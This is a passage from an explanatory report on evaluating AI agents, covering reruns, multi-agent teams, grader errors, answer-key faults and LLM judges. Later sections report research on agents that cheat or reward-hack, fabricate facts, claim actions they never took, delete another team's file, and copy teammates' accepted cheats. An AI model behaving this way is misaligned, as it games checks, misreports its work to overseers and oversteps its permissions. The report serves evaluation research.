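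Reruns are also unreliable if the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state with the same random seed always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same throughout, so an evaluator who checked only outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the effect on real agents is unknown.

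The conversation has to match the environment too. If an evaluator deletes a wrong cancellation from the conversation but leaves it in the database, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite one such experiment, ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code left by earlier repairs. Because the bugs were the same, this comparison is much better evidence that earlier mistakes cause later failures than a judge's reading of the transcripts would be.

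### Making one demand harder at a time

An evaluator can design tasks that show which demand an agent can't handle, instead of tracing a failure afterwards. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) built small artificial tasks that always take eight operations. They varied how many operations had to follow a fixed order, how many options each operation offered and how many changing values the agent had to track. They also varied whether the environment repeated the current values after each operation, and they recorded the type of the first error.

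Anand and colleagues first tried the tasks on simple programs with known weaknesses. One program, which could remember only two values, succeeded on about 76% of tasks overall. It solved every task in which the environment repeated the values, but only about 1% of those with eight values and no repetition, so the test correctly identified limited memory as the program's weakness.

A failure on such a task still has more than one possible remedy. Another program worked out all its answers at the start, so it needed no running memory of the values and solved tasks that the limited program failed. Some parts of the design also interacted strongly. Going from one value to eight didn't lower the two-value program's score when the environment repeated the values, but lowered it by about 99 points when it didn't.

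There is little evidence from language models. GPT-6 Luna completed 8 of 16 tasks. Seven of its failures came from choosing a wrong option and one from doing operations in the wrong order. A much smaller Qwen model completed none of 256, so there were no differences in success to compare. The method can diagnose simple programs, but Anand and colleagues don't claim to know which demands make current agents fail.

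### Penalising a good but unexpected route

A common objection to process measures is that they penalize agents for working in ways the designer didn't expect. LiveMACEBench may contain an example. When GPT-5.4 managed a team, it relied almost entirely on one specialist, and its collaboration score was only 0.265. Yet its return was 5.90%, compared with 3.45% for the base agent. It may not have needed the other specialists. The collaboration score would have been low whether or not it needed them, and one month of trading is too little to tell which was true.

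One approach is to check only for mistakes that would be wrong whichever route the agent takes. Rezaeian and colleagues don't compare a run with a reference solution, so an agent gets full credit for any sequence of valid calls. But their measure still counts a harmless rejected call against the run, even when it was the quickest way to find out what the tool required.

Another reply is to label exploration separately. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has a neutral label for exploratory steps that don't advance the task but do no damage. In *CodeTracer*, annotators mark an action as trial and error if the agent later reverses or replaces it. These labels are fairer to agents that take unusual routes, but someone still has to decide which steps were reasonable exploration. *AgentProcessBench* also marks every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects it, so one early error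 can cause many later steps to be marked wrong.

The objection is strong against scores that reward a particular style of work, such as consulting many specialists. In those cases, it is safer to use process measures to diagnose failures and outcome measures to rank agents. The objection is much weaker when the process is part of the task. If the airline's agent cancels a booking without the explicit yes that the policy requires, the final database is the same as if the customer had agreed, so τ-bench's grader can give full marks even though the trajectory, and only the trajectory, shows that the yes is missing.

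## How is collaboration between agents measured?

Two agents handle the insured customer's refund. The chat agent cancels her booking, and the refund agent pays back her 240 dollars. An evaluator can grade the pair like a single agent, by checking whether the right sum reached the right card. But the airline can't learn from the final state of the database whether it needs a second agent, or which of the two to fix when a refund goes wrong.

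### Chains, managers and committees

The airline's two agents form a short chain, in which each finishes its part and passes on the result. If the chat agent writes "please refund this customer's cancelled flight" and leaves out the amount, the refund agent has to ask, look it up or guess. A wrong amount is worse than a missing one, because the refund agent has no obvious reason to question it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar fault in a chain of agents that made forecasts. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

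The airline could instead use a manager agent that splits up the request, consults specialist agents and combines their answers. The manager can catch a specialist's mistake, but it can also introduce one, because the specialists receive only the information it sends them. If it shortens Monday's remark about the doctor to "customer can't travel", the fare-rules specialist gets no sign that a refund on health grounds might apply.

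Agents can also work as equals, reading each other's answers and revising their own until they agree. The agent that found the note may then be the only one in favour of a refund, and it may switch to the majority's answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* reports one discussion in which a correct minority view was lost this way, and another in which the agents moved towards the midpoint of their estimates. If one agent thinks the customer should get 240 dollars and another thinks she should get nothing, a compromise of 120 dollars is wrong whichever of them is right. The paper reports one case of each fault, which doesn't show how common they are.

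### One agent with the same budget

Suppose a single agent completes 60% of the airline's requests at 50 cents each, and a team of three completes 70% at 2 dollars each. The team seems to add 10 points. But a single agent that could also spend 2 dollars might use the money to check its own work, and complete 72%. The gain from teamwork at a budget $B$ is

$$G(B) = s_{\text{team}}(B) - s_{\text{one}}(B)$$

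where $s$ is the success rate. Here the gain is −2 points. The airline would do better to give its single agent more money.

Anthropic has reported that a research team with Claude Opus 4 as manager and Claude Sonnet 4 agents as specialists outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Readers need the token budgets of both systems to tell how much of such a gain comes from dividing the work, because several agents working in parallel can use several times as many tokens as one. A collaboration score like LiveMACEBench's doesn't show this either, because it measures how well a team works together, not whether one agent could have done the job.

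Communication also uses part of a team's budget, which leaves less for the task if the budget is fixed. If $n$ agents each send one message per round for $d$ rounds and read every message from the others, they read $n(n-1)d$ messages in total. With two rounds, that is 12 messages for three agents and 60 for six.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set out to compare teams with single agents on equal budgets in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: a manager with specialists, equals who discussed the task, a hybrid in which the manager's specialists could also talk to each other, and independent agents whose answers were simply joined. Every arrangement used the same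 prompts and tools, and single agents got more rounds of reasoning to make up for having no partners. The study covered six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

These are the average success rates on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | One agent | Manager and specialists | Equals in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
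| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, a manager with specialists scored 27.8% and a single agent scored 34.4%. Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%, but results ranged from +80.8% (a manager with specialists on finance tasks) to −70.0% (independent agents on Minecraft tasks).

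The trajectories suggest why. In the finance tasks, one specialist could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the manager then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent built a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

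The steps in the airline's request have to happen in order. The agent can't offer a cancellation until it knows the ticket type, and it can't refund anything until the customer agrees. A second agent would probably not raise the success rate, though the airline might still want one to handle payments so that the agent talking to customers can't move money.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per run. But they also report that single agents had almost the same overall success rate as teams with a manager, and about three times as much success per token. Both statements can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens in all, perhaps because their messages didn't count as reasoning. Extra tokens should favour the teams, so their losses in Minecraft are convincing, but some of their gain in finance may come from using more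 tokens.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held in 15 of the 16 cases they checked on the coding and command-line benchmarks, but it doesn't fit the office tasks, where the team of equals improved on a single agent's 62.9%. The statistical support is also weaker than they suggest. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and once they allowed for this, they could no longer confirm that the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. They could still confirm a different claim, that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well on.

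They also write that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a manager. These striking figures should be read with care because they are estimates of extra work, based on tokens. When they divided a team's rate of failed tasks by a single agent's, they got only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The paper's formula for choosing an arrangement is more useful. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, although it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates. An airline could use it to decide which arrangements to test first, then compare them on its own requests.

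Albayaydh and colleagues go further and say that the overhead of coordination often cancels the benefit of collaboration. But only 2 of the 27 papers in their review focus on teams, and the results in finance are a clear exception.

### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the benefits of adding agents levelled off earlier for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams that build web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as teams grew.

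In another experiment, Anthropic let swarms of agents build computer games for 12 hours. As the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code, and the share fell especially steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A smaller share can still mean more accepted changes. If 80 agents propose eight times as many changes as 10 agents and half as large a share is accepted, four times as many get in. But the games were bad whether the agents organised themselves, had set roles or took orders from a "CEO" agent, and counting accepted changes would not have revealed this.

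### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of team failures. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which expert annotators studied five open-source systems on 150 tasks. They used grounded theory, building the categories from what they read instead of starting with a list. The collection later grew to more than 1,600 labelled trajectories from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

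The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94% of the labels. A kappa this high is good evidence that different people can apply the labels consistently, but they could still agree on a label that misses the real cause.

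The table combines the 14 types with the group shares that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports from more than 200 trajectories.

| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 41.77% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
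| Verification | 21.30% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

If the airline's chat agent leaves out the refund amount, it is withholding information, and if the refund agent guesses the amount, it has failed to ask for clarification.

The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often teams fail. A single agent can also repeat steps, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a rate for nearly every failure type, which it describes as coming from its own agents. Repeating steps accounts for 15.7%, while withholding information and ignoring another agent's input account for only 0.8% and 1.9%. To measure the harm done by collaboration, an evaluator therefore has to run a single agent on the same tasks and count its MAST failures as well as the team's.

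Kim and colleagues did something close to this with their 2025 models. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams with a manager, 3.2% in teams of equals and 12.4% in hybrid teams. But teams with a manager left out necessary context less often than single agents did (8.3% compared with 15.8–25.2%).

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough to remove these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. The systems they studied, such as ChatDev and AutoGen, are now old, so the paper's percentages are not reliable estimates for agents in late 2026. The list of failure types also depends on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their own private records, as the refund agent would if it belonged to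 a separate payment company. Among these agents, three MAST types, including the loss of a shared conversation history, no longer arise, but new ones do. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

### Which agent is to blame?

A developer who wants to repair a team needs to know which agent failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, experts recorded the agent responsible, the step where it made its decisive error, and the reason. The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. For naming the exact step, Shah cites a figure of 14%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts. How good 53.5% is depends on team size, since a random guess would be right half the time in a team of two but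 only a tenth of the time in a team of ten.

These results are from 2025, and current models may well do better, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a newer method, calls the question of why such systems go off course a critical research gap. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) expect tracing to get harder as trajectories lengthen and agents depend more on each other.

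Even a perfect judge would have trouble when several agents share the fault, as three versions of the failed refund show.

- The chat agent omits the amount, and the refund agent guesses instead of asking. Correcting either mistake would save the refund. A rule that blames the earliest decisive error will always choose the chat agent, although it might be easier to make the refund agent reject any message without an amount.
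- The chat agent gives the wrong amount, and the refund agent also picks the wrong card. Correcting one mistake still leaves the customer with a bad refund, so no single step was decisive.
- Nobody ever told the chat agent to include the amount. The fault then lies with the airline's instructions, and naming either agent would be misleading.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure for this reason. But it examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether a fault is less common in successful runs. If the refund agent usually looks up missing amounts correctly, leaving the amount out of the message may contribute little to most failures.

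An evaluator can avoid some of these judgements by replacing one member of the team and keeping the rest. Kim and colleagues did this with strong and weak models on the web research tasks. In all three companies' model families, teams with strong specialists did better than teams with a strong manager. Among Anthropic's models, a weak manager with strong specialists scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. That 10-point gap could be due to chance, since each team attempted at most 100 tasks. The agreement between the three families is more persuasive.

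### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and the proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to write such a proof, congratulated Anthropic in *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena.

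The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could use the graph to find an unproved statement that was ready to work on. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says this caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning, and the second agent dropped its planned proof after checking the objection.

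Lean checked the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the agents' accounts of their own work to know that the team succeeded. But the proof is a poor record of what each agent contributed. An agent that spots a false statement may save the others days of work without writing a line of the final proof. About 7% of the final lines, not counting boilerplate, came from Anthropic's earlier failed attempts, in which the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. To measure the value of the cross-checking, Anthropic would have to repeat the project without it, which could take billions of tokens.

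The success after the switch to Prove2Me suggests that the platform helped, but a second run succeeded without it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes this run, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers worked on the theorem using a general-purpose database, with no researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first run. However, they ran a newer model, and they started with 47 proved lemmas from the first run and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much the larger team contributed.

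Neither run included a single agent for comparison, and giving one the same token budget would have been impractical. To write six billion tokens in 11 days, it would need to produce about 6,300 every second. At 100 tokens a second, it would take almost two years. A team can therefore be worthwhile even if it wastes tokens, provided the work divides well and someone needs it soon. Evaluators should give the single agent and the team the same amount of time as well as the same number of tokens, or report both time and tokens.

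The published accounts also give little idea of how often such a team would succeed. They describe one finished proof for each set-up and "a number of" failed attempts before the first. While preparing the second, Martin and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because the agents shared a machine that ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. An evaluator testing the whole system would count those runs as failures, but one testing only the agents might not.

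## How does an evaluator know that a run really succeeded?

Few tasks have a grader as strict as Lean. When the airline's agent handles the insured customer's request, the grader can fail a good run (a wrongful failure) or pass a bad one (a wrongful pass).

### Four kinds of grader

A final-state check, such as τ-bench's database comparison, always gives the same result for the same final state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites this as one reason the benchmark is well suited to studying reliability. But the check doesn't cover anything that leaves the database unchanged. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's booking correctly, then wrongly tell her that all basic economy tickets are refundable. The run would pass, though she may lose money on her next ticket. The check also fails good runs when the answer key is wrong or leaves out an acceptable final state.

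Benchmarks such as SWE-bench grade an agent's code with software tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests can pass code that breaks on other inputs, and they can fail good code for not meeting a requirement the task never stated. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested* (2026) describes tasks whose tests require an exact error message that the task description doesn't give. For *Veritas* (2026), researchers altered the reference solutions to tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the official tests still accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. Some of those 44 may have been correct, so the one-third acceptance rate is not an error rate, but the tests probably miss many faults. The researchers excluded 22 of 66 tasks because the unaltered reference solution failed the task's own tests, a failure they attributed to their environment.

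Human experts can read the whole trajectory and recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested* found that people had labelled some coding tasks as well specified although the key information was behind a web link that the model was not allowed to open. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, went through double-blind annotation and then expert review. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found many errors in it, with the help of an LLM agent that detected more of them than earlier human experts had.

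LLM judges read trajectories much faster than people and can grade things that are hard to check with a program, such as whether the agent explained a rule correctly. Their verdicts are less predictable than a program's, so the evaluator has to compare a sample of them with human verdicts.

### What grading errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $f$ the share of good runs that the grader wrongly fails, and $g$ the share of bad runs that it wrongly passes. The evaluator then observes a pass rate of

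$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,(1-f) + (1-p)\,g$$

Suppose a grader fails 5% of good runs ($f$) and passes 10% of bad ones ($g$). An agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time then passes $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 90.75\%$ of its runs. About half of its recorded failures (4.75 of the 9.25 percentage points) are good runs that the grader marked wrong.

| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Recorded failures that are wrong | Recorded passes that are wrong |
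|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.0% | 1% | 30% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 18% | 3% |
| 95% | 90.75% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94.15% | 85% | 0.1% |

As an agent improves, wrongful failures become a bigger problem than wrongful passes, because the grader has more good runs to misjudge and fewer bad ones. Suppose the grader fails 5% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones. If a developer raises the agent's true success rate from 95% to 99%, true failures fall by four fifths, but recorded failures fall only from 9.25% to 5.85%. A developer who then reads the runs marked as failures to find the agent's remaining faults will mostly be reading good runs.

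An evaluator who knows the two error rates can correct the score:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - g}{1 - f - g}$$

But the evaluator has to estimate those rates, usually by having people re-mark a sample of runs. If they find that the grader failed 5 of 100 good runs, the estimate of $f$ has a standard error of about 2 points. Putting 3% or 7% into the formula instead of 5% gives a true success rate of 92.8% or 97.3%. The agent might therefore fail about 7% of the time or less than 3%, and running it on more tasks would not show which. The evaluator would have to re-mark more runs or improve the grader.

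Grading errors also cluster in practice, although the formula assumes they are spread evenly. If a task's answer key is wrong, the grader marks every good run at that task as a failure, and some agents lose more marks this way than others.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench's airline and shop tasks by hand. Their corrections cover 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the same number that Princeton HAL lists as faulty. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In a shop task, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the answer key listed the same item as its replacement.

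Cuadron and colleagues estimated that these faults capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. They corrected the keys, added missing details to the customers' instructions, and tested three models on the original and corrected versions of the airline tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
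| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

The corrections moved GPT-5 from last to first. The gaps between models on the original tasks are small enough to be chance, but GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen3-Thinking only 9, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The instructions changed along with the answer keys, so we can't tell how much of each gain came from fairer grading and how much from clearer instructions.

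Some corrections are unconvincing. One only removes unnecessary searches from the answer key, which could not have changed the final database. Another concerns a customer who claims that someone approved the cancellation by phone. The original key has the agent look up the booking without cancelling it, while the corrected key has the agent cancel. Cancelling on the customer's word seems riskier, so the original key may have been right.

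Princeton HAL dropped the 24 tasks. The highest success rate on its leaderboard is 58.8% for the full set and 83.1% for the remaining 26 tasks, listed as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of that difference may be because the dropped tasks were also harder.

τ-bench can be too generous as well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced a set of guidelines called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, points out that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. This can happen when the right decision is to refuse the customer's request, because the correct database is then the one the agent started with. *Veritas* counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing. An agent that crashed immediately would leave the database in exactly the right state. Evaluators can look for this fault by running an agent that does nothing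 and reading any task it passes. *Veritas* reports such a check on 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a related science benchmark, and doing nothing failed on all of them.

According to the checklist paper, faults in tasks and grading can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, an agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks could score 40%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark with complicated grading, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

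### 150 failures on screen

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks wrongly fail agents that operate websites and desktop software. They reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots from 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task and the grader was wrong. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One task asked for the computer's battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Together, 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

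The type of grader seemed to matter. On WebArena, which compares answers, web addresses and page contents with a key, 5 of 23 failures were graded wrongly. On AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, no failures were graded wrongly, but 5 of 23 tasks were broken, some by search engines that no longer worked or by tests meant to keep bots out. On WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in a business database, 23 of 24 failures were genuine and one was unclear. These samples are too small for exact comparisons.

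The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so it isn't the $f$ in the formula. If an agent passes 70 of 100 runs and 10.7% of the 30 recorded failures are wrong, the grader has failed about 3 of 73 good runs, or 4.4%. With a better agent, a larger share of the same grader's recorded failures would be wrong. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit also can't show how many of the benchmarks' recorded successes were wrong.

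### The end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, which included some tasks that no agent could solve. For over a year, AI companies reported scores on it in almost every major release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommends switching to SWE-bench Pro.

One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, according to Useful Machines. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other problems. Some of the tests rejected working solutions, so a score in the eighties could be close to the highest an agent can get by fixing bugs properly. The other reason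 was that the problems and their solutions had leaked into training data.

On the 731 public tasks of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too, using software that reviews agents' attempts and flags suspicious tasks. The table above suggests why an audit becomes urgent when pass rates get about that high. If an agent truly succeeds on 80% of tasks and the grader wrongly fails 5% of its successful runs, almost a fifth of its recorded failures are the grader's mistakes.

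### The right result by the wrong procedure

A correct answer key still leaves the agent's conduct unexamined. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had three models attempt τ-bench's tasks four times each and checked the procedure in every run. They kept τ-bench's own mark $U$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and multiplied it by six further marks:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

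Each mark is 1 only if the agent met the corresponding condition throughout the run. In the formula's order, the conditions are that the agent followed the policy in its actions, described the policy truthfully, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered her questions. If any mark is 0, an otherwise successful run becomes what Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success.

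| Model | Shop: original → stricter | Airline: original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the shop domain, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on outcomes but lower once procedure also counted. Under this stricter standard, no model succeeded in all four runs on more than 24% of tasks. Mistral often made up facts such as prices and flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had agreed to, then never made the tool call. Such a run can pass only if the answer key didn't require the action.

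The stricter score treats every violation as equally serious. An invented confirmation number and a slightly wrong account of a baggage rule both reduce the score to zero, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how many runs an airline manager would want to reverse. The models tested are from 2025, but the broader finding that τ-bench's grader misses many violations doesn't depend on the models, because it follows from grading the final database.

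Some of these violations do leave a trace in the environment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks in which an agent can easily make a change that nobody authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The meeting includes people from another company, and the agent can send them all new invitations without asking. A check of the whole final state, like the one in ComplexMCP, would catch this but would miss a false statement to a customer.

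### How far to trust an LLM judge

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, giving it the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. They checked its findings in three ways. For two kinds of error, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the expected ones and confirmed about 90% of the judge's findings. For the other kinds, people confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings. People also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt successes and agreed with the judge on about 94–95% of them. The last figure is probably higher because a run needs only one real violation to count as corrupt.

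These are good results, but the checks covered only the violations the judge reported. It may have missed others, so the true number of corrupt successes could be higher. The judge was also the same model as one of the agents, and the study didn't test whether it was more lenient with that agent's runs.

An accuracy of about 90% is also much less useful for rare faults. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 runs and is right about 90% of the good runs and 90% of the bad ones. If 500 runs contain a violation, it correctly flags 450 of them and wrongly flags 50 good runs, so nine in ten flags are right. If only 20 contain a violation, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 98 good runs, so about five in six flags are wrong. An evaluator who wants to count rare violations therefore has to read the flagged runs or use a much more accurate judge.

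Dong and colleagues used two LLM judges from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model. The two disagreed on 74 of the 150 failed runs. That count includes cases where both judges blamed the agent but chose different diagnoses, so they disagreed less often about whether the agent was at fault. People then reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the runs on which the judges agreed. Using two judges lets people focus on the doubtful cases, but if both judges make the same mistake on a run, people can catch it only if that run is among the 30.

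### Agents that cheat

An agent can also earn a pass by cheating, either getting round the task or breaking its rules instead of doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

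With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than fooling a grader. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The rates therefore describe how agents behave, and an evaluator can't use them as $g$ in the formula.

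The figures in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) fit the formula better. Across 22 models on a set of security tasks, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. If the grader made no other errors, it passed $(41.5 - 26.1)/(100 - 26.1) = 21\%$ of the runs that should have failed. The strictest prompt against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although for four models a prompt against cheating increased it.

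Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test and on how carefully evaluators look for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in its security tests had cheated, with rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used an LLM monitor to review the trajectories and adjusted it to reduce false alarms. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

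When agents work in teams, the evaluator also has to consider what they learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could read any teammate's work. Some of them may have taken the instruction as permission. The influence of teammates is clearer, since 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% cheated. If agents share a record of past submissions, one cheat can therefore corrupt many later runs, and catching it may not prevent this.

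### When the answers leak

Test material can also reach a model before the test starts. If a model has trained on a published bug and its fix, it may reproduce the fix from memory. The grader is right to pass the run, because the bug is gone, but the pass is weak evidence that the agent could fix a new bug. Dong and colleagues also warn that an agent with web access can find the benchmark's answers during a run. Kapoor and colleagues saw this in their logs, and scores dropped when Cursor cut off such access, which suggests how much it can inflate them.

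Keeping the test private prevents most of this, and Gray Swan keeps its own test private. This is harder when an outside evaluator wants to test a company's private model. Either the evaluator sends the test to the company's servers, where the company could read it, or the company gives the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it wants to protect.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the test together inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can inspect. Cryptographic checks let both sides verify that the protections are in place.

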